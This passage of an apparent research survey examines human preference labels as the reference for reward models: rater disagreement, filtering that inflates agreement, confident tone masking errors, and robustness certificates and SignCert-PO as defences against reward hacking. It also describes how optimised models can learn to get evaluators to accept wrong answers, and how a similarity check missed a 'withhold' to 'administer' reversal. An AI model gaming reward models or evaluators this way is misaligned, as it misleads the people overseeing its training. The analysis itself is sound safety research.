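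Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models against each feature, on new pairs in which the worse response had it. Disagreement with people fell by about 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both rises are within the margin of error, but they are what one would expect from a reward model's version of an invariance error, in which the model learns to give less weight to something people value, or already gave it less weight than people do.

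These comparisons pair a response with a rewrite of itself. They measure how a feature shifts preference, but they don't test reWordBench's assumption that the preference between two different responses stays the same when both are altered. To test this, one group of people could choose between the original responses and another group between the altered ones, and the experimenter could count the pairs on which the majority switches. A third group should judge the originals again, because the majority among three people can switch by chance. If 12% of pairs switch between the two groups that saw the originals and 15% switch after a paraphrase, the paraphrase accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

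## Human preferences as the reference for reward models

The reference for a reward model is what people prefer, and people agree on that much less than on unaltered digits, about which the viewers in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment were almost always unanimous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers two collections of paired chatbot responses. In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, raters split over which response was better on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, they split on 24%. Neither count includes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Many preference pairs are therefore ambiguous, as the duck-rabbit drawings are.

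### Agreement before and after filtering

Some newer datasets report much higher agreement, but often after removing ratings or samples on which raters disagreed. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three closest to one another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did the same for pairs of responses, then dropped any pair on which those three ratings still differed widely. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed samples on which its raters reached no consensus.

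Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α are the usual measures of agreement between raters. Both are 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

| Dataset | Agreement | What the researchers removed first |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | κ = 0.27 | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2, all ratings | κ = 0.39 | Nothing |
| HelpSteer2, released version | κ = 0.71 | All but the three closest ratings |
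| HelpSteer3-Preference | κ = 0.89 | All but the three closest ratings, then pairs with large disagreements |
| Omni-Reward | α = 0.70 | 15% of samples, for lack of consensus |

(The two HelpSteer2 figures measure slightly different things. The first concerns the difference between two responses' scores, the second the helpfulness score of a single response, for which κ was 0.47 at the start.)

Keeping only the closest ratings raises agreement even when raters answer at random. Suppose five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B. At least three must get the same result, so the three closest answers are always unanimous. The effect is weaker in HelpSteer3-Preference, which uses a six-step scale and has only three raters for some pairs. Wang and colleagues also recruited specialists and monitored their work, which probably increased real agreement. Still, the 0.89 measures agreement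 only among the ratings that were kept, and two new raters would probably agree less.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time, but 90% of their answers did not contradict each other. In most disagreements, one person preferred an idea and the other called a tie.

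### Noise or a lasting difference

Raters may disagree because their answers are unreliable or because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues argue mainly for the second explanation. They read samples of the disputed pairs and found that differences in length had contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response had contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. In one example, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and people could easily differ over which they prefer.

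A plausible reason for a disagreement doesn't show that it would last, however. The same rater might choose the short answer today and the long one next week. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a single round of anonymous forced choices cannot settle the matter, because very different groups of raters can produce the same even split:

| Why the votes split evenly | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
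|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes from one occasion to the next | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but everyone must choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Their remedy is to ask some people twice and to let some decline to choose. Code an answer of A as +1 and B as −1. Each rater then has an average answer m, and τ is the variance of m across raters, which measures lasting disagreement. Two answers differ with a probability of one half of (1 minus their average product). That average product is μ² for two different raters, where μ is the average of m over everyone, and μ² + τ for one rater asked twice. Subtracting gives

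P(two raters disagree) − P(one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer) = τ/2.

If different raters disagree on 35% of pairs and individual raters change their minds on 20%, lasting differences account for 15 percentage points.

Raters often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for responses they had first called much better and 59% for those they had called slightly better. With so few answers, the overall rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 78%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites agreement between different people of 66% on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, and 81% on another benchmark. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but the figures make it risky to assume that every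 disagreement between raters reflects different values.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases from two existing datasets. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0. Removing the least consistent raters from the harmfulness data changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

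The more consistent raters also gave higher harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour severe raters as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

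Some differences in preference are clearly about values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses written to reflect different values. To someone struggling with a loss, for example, one reply might offer the comfort of faith and another a secular reminder that healing takes time. Preferences varied widely within every country. Part of that variation is noise, because each person saw only 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven bore on any one dimension of values. But a religious reader and a secular one can prefer different condolences even when both read them carefully.

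The survey also found that datasets can hide such differences. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses sampled from the same language model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security before self-expression. Raters may agree about four similar responses because the sample lacks one they would have disagreed about.

Reward models often don't reflect disagreement among raters, even when the data contain it. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for a pair of responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, and 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

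### Confident wording and bold type

Presentation can change ratings even when it makes a response no better, or makes it worse. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving language models hidden instructions about tone. The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in a cautious, authoritative, simple or technical style, or with no tone instruction. One group of online raters scored the 1,500 responses for quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 of the responses.

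| Instruction to the model | Responses in which raters marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, as if to a child | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

(The figures leave out responses in which the model refused to answer.)

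Raters marked errors in 2.2% of the authoritative responses, the fewest of any style, and marked the most errors in the cautious ones. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of the authoritative responses and 12.5% of the cautious ones. They checked only about 60 responses in each style, so chance could explain the difference between the two styles, but it could hardly explain the difference between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6%.

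Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This is harder to interpret, because the instructions changed content as well as tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, so raters may have marked them down for containing less. The error counts don't have this problem, because the raters and the researchers judged the same text.

An earlier experiment in the same study suggests how tone might affect judgements of fact. Raters sometimes saw a response that a model had written for a different prompt. They rightly called it irrelevant, but also rated it less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression apparently lowered their ratings of unrelated qualities, and a good one may raise them.

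Votes from real users show smaller effects. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government site where people compare two anonymous models. With other measured features held constant, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. In an even contest, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%, and greater length by 8.3%.

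Small advantages can still add up for a model that always writes the same way. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no better than the original, so the adjustment may have removed useful information along with bias. Nobody assigned the formatting at random, and a writer who puts key terms in bold may also organise an answer better.

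*Mind the Style* (2026) found no significant difference between a friendly chatbot and a direct one in how helpful people thought they were (6.16 vs. 5.98) or how much people liked them, though a small effect of tone remains possible.

### Minutes, tools and expertise

Elsayed and colleagues had to hide a picture after 63 milliseconds to make people err, but people rating text can rush even without a time limit. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took a median of 47 to 48 seconds to judge a conversation, then about five minutes on average to explain their judgement. The raters in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read every word in 108 seconds, a rater would need to read more than 550 words a minute, about twice a normal speed, and would have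 no time left to score the stories on six scales.

Hosking and colleagues told their error checkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the checkers had to read a prompt and two responses and look for several kinds of error in each response, so they probably looked up few facts.

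More time may help, but these studies don't show by how much, because none gave some raters more time than others for the same task. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read before they chose. Raters who reread passages agreed with others more often, while long, looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. Difficult pairs could cause both the looping and the disagreement.

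Expertise changes how people judge a response. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that experts considered dismissive of someone's troubles. In 48% of these conversations, at least one online rater thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The contrast is partly due to the larger number of online raters, since a larger group is more likely to include one unusual rater.

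Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), they reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos, including some judgements with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements, a d′ of about 1.1. Experts are also expensive. The lawyers who compared legal documents for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could spend up to 20 minutes on each evaluation. The benchmark values the time of lawyers at its partner firms at $1,000 an hour, so a full 20 minutes would cost about $333.

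Tools and procedures have a mixed record. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave people extended time and unrestricted web search to check a language model's answers, and some also received structured assistance. The assistance did not improve accuracy overall. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote code. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

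### When the answer is beyond the checker

Extra time can help a hurried viewer who misreads a picture, but it helps much less when a rater lacks the knowledge to recognise a mistake. The rater then has to judge by visible qualities such as confidence, layout and fluency, and a reward model trained on those choices learns to score responses by the same qualities. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning then optimise for these qualities. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human preferences can make evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers.

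For some tasks, even leading experts can now make mistakes when checking a model's answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, who had already worked out the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

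The agent's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every case the agent's answer matched the corrected solution. A reward model trained on the first round of marking would have learned to penalise correct physics, and a test based on those marks would have counted a reward model as wrong for favouring the correct answers.

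The episode is strong evidence against treating an expert's first verdict as the truth. It is weaker evidence that people cannot serve as the reference at all, because people also found the errors once the agent's answers gave them a reason to look. The specialists could correct the errors because each problem had a definite answer, usually a number that nobody could guess. When the agent disagreed with the answer key, they could redo the calculation to settle it. If a response is strategic advice or a long argument, nobody may notice that the rater was wrong.

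The recheck also covered only final answers. A rater would have a much harder job judging the agent's whole derivation in a field where few people can follow the notation.

### When no fact lies behind the preference

The argument from uncheckable answers assumes that an answer can be wrong. No physicist or proof checker could refute someone's preference for the shorter of two condolence messages. Matters of taste and value lack the fourth candidate for a correct label, a fact that doesn't depend on viewers, so people remain the right reference however capable models become.

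Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, for example, agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked to propose new ones, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting. An agent can be right about an integral even when every specialist is wrong, but it is much less clear what it would mean for every physicist to be wrong about which problems physicists find interesting.

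The reference in such cases should still be a considered preference rather than a rating made in 47 seconds. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and under equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits the person's related attitudes. These tests would exclude the three ratings of "Hello", but not the ratings of someone who consistently prefers confident answers because they sound knowledgeable. A considered preference should therefore also hold after the person learns the relevant facts.

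This last condition helps separate bias from taste in presentation. An experimenter could tell raters which claims in each response are false and ask them to choose again. Many who had picked an authoritative but mistaken answer would presumably switch. Those who prefer lists to dense paragraphs, as most raters did in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, would have no reason to change their minds, and a reward model that shares their preference is not making a mistake.

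Considered preferences may not exist until someone asks for them. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that people often build a judgement from the options and cues in front of them. If so, two ways of informing a rater might lead to two different considered preferences. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't make anything else a better authority than the person. Researchers therefore have to report how they asked, much as vision researchers have to report how long viewers looked at an image.

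### A joke, a proof and medical advice

| | What makes one response better | Whose judgement counts | What longer checking does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | The intended audience finds it funnier | The audience's | Little, and it may spoil the joke |
| Proof | Every step follows | Nobody's; people and software can only find out | Finds errors |
| Medical advice | It is true, and it suits the patient's aims | Evidence for the facts, the patient for the aims | Finds errors and may change what the patient wants |

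For jokes, a reader's quick reaction may be the best one to record. A joke has failed if readers laugh only after studying it for 20 minutes, and experts can't overrule an audience that didn't laugh. But taste isn't arbitrary. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared works for aesthetic quality, and their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92. Anyone building a reward model for jokes needs to decide whose laughter counts, and people with different senses of humour may need different models.

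Human votes are only evidence of whether a proof is correct. An argument with a gap in it still has the gap if nine mathematicians out of ten accept it. Software that checks a formal version step by step is a better reference than any panel, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Preferring the shorter or clearer of two valid proofs is a matter of taste.

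Medical advice depends on both facts and the patient's preferences. Telling someone on the blood thinner warfarin to take ibuprofen is dangerous, however kind the response sounds, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. But whether a life-prolonging treatment is worth months of nausea depends on the patient, and even a doctor who knows every trial can be wrong about that.

Specialists don't always agree even on the quality of a reply's emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support on three qualities. They agreed well on how much a reply soothes the user (κ = 0.80) but poorly on how much it endorses them (κ = 0.40). A single preference between two medical responses mixes these judgements with a judgement of safety. If a rater prefers the warmer response and it contains an error about ibuprofen, the vote reliably records the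 tone they liked but is a bad label for which advice is safe. A reward model would have a usable reference for both if a patient judged the tone and someone who had checked the drug interactions judged the safety.

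## What a certificate for a reward model can establish

The counterpart of a classifier's certificate for a reward model is a proof that the better of two responses keeps the higher score when someone rewords them. Such a proof takes only a few lines, but its value depends on which rewordings it covers.

### A certificate for a ranking

Suppose a reward model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and computes the score from that list. Suppose also that the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance the embedding moves. (L is called a Lipschitz constant. LipSim's network, for example, is built so that L is 1.) Response A scores higher than response B by a gap g. If rewording moves A's embedding by a distance a and B's by a distance b, then in the worst case A's score falls by L × a and B's rises by L × b, so

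new gap ≥ g − L(a + b).

The gap stays positive if a and b are both below g/(2L). With a gap of 0.8 and L = 2, A still scores higher as long as each response moves less than 0.2. If only one response changes, it can move up to 0.4.

Rescaling the scores does not help, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies both g and L by ten. The certificate also guarantees only the order of the scores, not the size of the gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.8 predicts that 69% of people prefer A, but this can fall to barely above 50% near the edge of the region.

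The hard part is finding a useful L. Most reward models end in a linear layer, which computes the score as w · h + b from a list of features h. For this layer, L is the length of w. But a certificate for the last layer measures distance between features, so two very different texts are at distance zero if the model gives them the same features.

A certificate that starts from the text has to bound L for the whole network. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) describes language models trained with such a bound enforced throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and L below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for a standard model. To match the standard model, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴, which would shrink the radius in the example to 4 × 10⁻²⁶⁵. The network's true sensitivity is probably far lower, but the certificate has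 to use the proven bound.

### Paraphrases and negations at the same distance

For embeddings scaled to length 1, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity to the original of 0.96, or a distance of about 0.28. Negating the sentence gives a similarity of 0.98. The harmless change lies outside the example's region, while the negation lies at its edge.

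In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safety check in working software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. The check raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One rewrite turned an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it. The similarity between those two instructions was 0.9608.

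After conversion to distances, the 56 altered instructions were about 0.024 to 0.58 from their originals, and 15 faithful rewrites were about 0.12 to 0.51 from theirs. A radius small enough to exclude every altered instruction would also exclude every faithful rewrite.

A small L widens the certificate but makes this worse, because it also limits how differently the model can score texts that it needs to separate. The "withhold" and "administer" instructions are 0.28 apart, so a reward model that used this embedding with L = 2 could score them at most 0.56 apart. Even if it ranked them correctly, it could not predict that more than 64% of people would prefer the safe instruction.

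Part of the problem is that reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words, so a raw comparison reflects differences in wording as well as meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations rated the paraphrase as more similar 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings can therefore carry the needed information. But the best cut-off differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity between closely and freely worded pairs, so no single radius suited both. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind.

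*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also reports that some encoders place negated sentences farther from the original than lightly altered ones, while others place them nearer. The method separated the two kinds of sentence less well as sentences grew longer, which suggests it would work poorly on chatbot responses of several paragraphs.

### Certificates for text classifiers and search engines

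Most certificates for text count changes to the words or characters instead of measuring distance between embeddings. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) was among the first, and *SAFER* (2020) adapted randomised smoothing to the same task. SAFER certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same however an attacker swaps words for synonyms listed in a given table. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against a stated number of changed tokens, the words or word pieces that a model reads.

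Other certificates cover much more than synonyms. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that some texts keep their classification when any single word is replaced by any other. Keeping the classification may be right for a long film review, where one word rarely decides the verdict, but it would be wrong for a response whose safety depends on the word "never".

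*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures the size of a change to a text by the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, its classifier had a verified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. One edit can turn "this drug is now safe" into "this drug is not safe". That edit would leave an article's topic unchanged but could easily reverse a preference between two medical answers, so a region of edits that is suitable for a topic classifier can be unsuitable for a reward model.

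The closest work to a ranking certificate comes from web search. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) certify that swapping synonyms in a document outside the top K results cannot move it into the top K. Their smoothed ranker scores many randomly reworded copies of a document and averages the scores, which run from 0 to 1.

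The proof relies on the large overlap between a word's set of possible random replacements and its synonym's set. If the sets overlap by 90%, replacing one word with a synonym can raise a document's average score by at most 0.1, and replacing n words can raise it by at most 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Three replacements can add at most about 0.27, so a document that trails another by 0.3 cannot catch up. Four could add about 0.34, so it might.

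With two documents and K = 1, this certifies a pairwise ranking, although the attacker may change only the lower-ranked document. Obtaining the certificate lowers accuracy. On a standard search benchmark, the score for how near the top the first relevant result appears fell from 0.443 to 0.364. The certificate also concerns relevance to a query, which synonyms rarely affect, whereas a preference can depend on tone and exact wording.

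Nobody appears to have published a comparable certificate that covers changes to the text a reward model reads. The components needed to build one exist, but the nearest published result for reward models certifies something else.

### The sign-preservation radius

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) keeps the responses fixed and examines how much the reward model could change before its judgment of a response flips.

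In the training method they study, a language model writes K responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the average of the K scores. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so if a bad response's advantage has the wrong sign, the language model learns to produce more responses like it.

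The perturbation applies to w, the weights of the reward model's final layer. Let h_j be the features of response j and h̄ the group's average features. The advantage is then

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄).

Changing the weights by δ adds δ · (h_j − h̄). A change of size ε does the most damage when it points directly against the current sign, and it then shifts the advantage by ε‖h_j − h̄‖. The sign therefore cannot flip until ε reaches

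Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

This is the certified sign-preservation radius. Two responses that each have an advantage of 0.6 can have different radii. The radius is 0.6 for a response 1 unit from the group's average features and 0.2 for a response 3 units away.

Ono and colleagues' training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each response's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where Δ_j is the response's radius. With ε = 0.3, the response with a radius of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5, and the one with a radius of 0.2 gets −0.5, which reverses the direction of its training update. The method sets ε so that a chosen share of the responses in each batch gets a negative weight. That share was 40% in the best setting for the smallest model.

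The certificate is exact only if the rest of the reward model stays fixed. Ono and colleagues prove that the radius for the final layer is at least as large as an approximate radius for all the parameters together. The final-layer radius therefore can't serve as a guarantee for the whole model, because a smaller change spread over all the layers might flip the sign.

They therefore tested whether the radius still predicts which signs are stable. On 500 prompts with eight responses each, they added random noise to every parameter of the reward model, and separately to the embeddings of the input text. The radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often signs stayed the same under parameter noise, and 0.67 under embedding noise. It is a good guide to which signs are fragile, but adding random noise to the embeddings doesn't test the worst case or the effect of rewording the text.

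The effect on reward hacking was large in some settings. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, and the measure was how often the trained model's output beat a reference response.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
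| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

With the smallest model, the standard method peaked at 55.8% and then collapsed, so most of SignCert-PO's advantage there comes from avoiding the collapse. To avoid it, SignCert-PO still needed the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. Both methods collapsed when the researchers greatly weakened that penalty.

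Only models scored these outputs. The "gold" standard was either a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, and the same model had labelled the preferences used to train the reward model under test. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its gold score on the evaluation prompts. A third model, Gemma 3, ranked the methods in the same order for the smallest model, though with lower figures (13.3% for the standard method and 43.7% for SignCert-PO). The experiment is good evidence that fragile signs contribute to reward hacking when a small reward model imitates a larger one. It can't show what happens when human ratings are mistaken, since a reward model that has firmly learned to favour confident errors may give them a sign that is stable but wrong, or one that is right for the wrong reason.

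### Guarantees about the training data

Another kind of guarantee covers mislabelled or malicious training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so an altered example affects only one model.

The same idea would work for preferences. Suppose 50 reward models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote between responses A and B, and 40 vote for A. Someone who altered 14 training examples could switch at most 14 votes, which would leave A ahead by 26 to 24. That guarantee covers A and B only exactly as written, so a single typo in A could still change all 50 votes. It also covers only a limited number of bad labels. If raters throughout the data prefer errors that sound authoritative, all 50 models will learn that preference.

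*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) guarantees a limit on how much errors in a reward model's estimates can disturb the training of a language model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes to the input either.

### From a certificate to a safe reward

Suppose somebody did publish an input certificate for a reward model. To conclude that the model will rank optimised outputs as people would, one needs four premises:

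1. The reward model ranks A above B throughout the permitted region.
2. People's preference between A and B is the same throughout the region.
3. People prefer A to B as originally written.
4. The outputs that best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning produces lie inside the region.

The constant-output premise is the only one about the model alone, so a proof could establish it. Without a proof, the evidence is mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persisted when a language model paraphrased every response in the benchmark. But the transformations in reWordBench, by Wu and colleagues, often reversed rankings, as did the rewrites in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. Paraphrases that preserve the ranking can't prove the premise, however many are tested, because a single reversal inside the region would refute it.

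**Constant preference.** The measurements of negations count against this premise for regions based on embeddings, and synonym regions have a similar weakness. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people individual word swaps from four attacks and asked whether each preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, the best of the four, only 24% of swaps shown in context scored above "somewhat agree". If swaps are independent, three swaps all preserve the meaning only 0.24³, or about 1.4%, of the time. By this reasoning, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks changed the meaning.

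That estimate concerns swaps chosen to fool a classifier, and swaps from a carefully made synonym table should preserve meaning more often. Swaps with higher similarity scores were also more likely to preserve it. Still, the risk grows with the number of swaps. If each swap independently has a 95% chance of being harmless, the chance that 20 swaps are all harmless is 36%. Swaps change labels less often than they change meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, people's labels for original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. But a preference can depend on details that don't affect the label.

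Some theoretical work assumes that people's preferences are smooth. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant but does not measure it. Even if the constant exists, it may be too large to help. If people would score the "withhold" and "administer" instructions 5 points apart, the constant is at least 5/0.28, or about 18. For a pair with a true gap of 0.8, smoothness then guarantees an unchanged preference only up to a distance of about 0.022. Raters split on many pairs, and for these the true gap, and therefore the guaranteed distance, may be close to zero.

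**Correct original ranking.** If a reward model ranks the original pair wrongly, a certificate proves that it stays wrong on every certified variation that leaves people's preference unchanged. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, while the benchmark was being built, reward models were good at spotting errors that a language model had been told to make but had more trouble with errors that arose naturally. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and avoid being swayed by style, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses it to test for insensitivity to small differences in content. Human labels can establish whether the original ranking is correct for the pairs people have judged, to the extent that the raters are reliable.

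**Optimised outputs inside the region.** This is the weakest of the four. A language model in training writes new responses instead of making small edits to ones that people have already compared. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with the standard method, the reward model's agreement with the gold model on pairs of new responses fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the language model drifted from its starting point. SignCert-PO kept agreement at around 60%, so the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about two pairs in five.

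The usual penalty on drift limits how much the language model's probabilities change overall, but it does not guarantee the missing premise that each response is close to one people have judged. A developer could compute a new certificate around every new response, but the correct ranking at its centre would be unknown until someone provided it. Accepting only responses close to approved ones would satisfy the premise, but it would limit the language model to lightly edited stock answers.

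Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the model ranks A and B as people do, and the preferred response will still be dangerous if both are.

### Requirements that a developer can write down

One alternative is to specify which changes must not affect the score and build the model to ignore them. For example, one transformation in reWordBench replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look identical. A program could convert all such letters to a standard form before the text reaches the reward model. The score would then be the same for every combination of lookalike letters, and proving this would not require a distance or Lipschitz constant. Readers' preferences would not change either, since they see no difference.

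Few requirements are as clear. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, leaves the other response unchanged, and records whether the reward model's preference flips. This test is sensible for a developer who has decided that these features should not count. But people often do care about them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, for example, showed a strong preference for lists. A written requirement can therefore make the model worse by the standard of the people who use it, although they can at least read the requirement and object to it.

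### Checks by program or proof

A region is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. A test suite can run each new piece of code, and a proof checker can examine each new proof, so nobody has to assume that a judgement about one response also holds for nearby ones. Checking each output directly also removes the problem of outputs that leave the region.

The guarantee covers only what is checked. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a valid proof may be of the wrong statement. Optimisation tends to find such gaps, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* addresses hacking of both automatically verified and learned rewards. There is no program to check most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice or a condolence message.

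### Panels at the edge of the region

For those requests, people can test the premise about preferences directly. A panel should judge the rewordings within the certified region that are most likely to break the premise, namely reversals, changed quantities and weakened warnings, rather than random ones. Frias found the last two harder for the deployed check to catch than plain negation, so a panel that saw only negations would miss the worst cases. Morris and colleagues asked readers whether a rewording kept the meaning, but a panel for a reward model should say which response it prefers.

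The scale is manageable. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, had five online workers each rate 5,581 altered texts, about 28,000 ratings in all. One attack had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which any reader would catch. A panel that finds such a case has refuted the claim for that region, but finding none does not prove the claim, because a more inventive search might still find one.

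### Guarantees of agreement with people

Another approach guarantees an average rate of agreement instead of covering every input. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to language models that judge pairs of responses. It compares the judge's answers with human preferences on a calibration set to find a confidence level above which the two agree often enough. The judge then answers only when it is that confident, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or abstains. On part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while answering almost 80% of the cases.

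*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to choices among 5, 10 or 20 responses. The method makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α, then either picks one response from it, with an error rate of at most ε, or abstains. If α and ε are both 10%, then when the judge answers, it agrees with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

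These guarantees refer to people directly, which no input certificate does, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to meet with reward models. New cases must come from the same source as the calibration set, and a language model trained to score well with the judge produces different cases. Li and colleagues also assume that each set of responses has exactly one human favourite, although raters often disagree even when there are only two responses. An average agreement of 81% is also compatible with failure on every request of a rare and dangerous kind.

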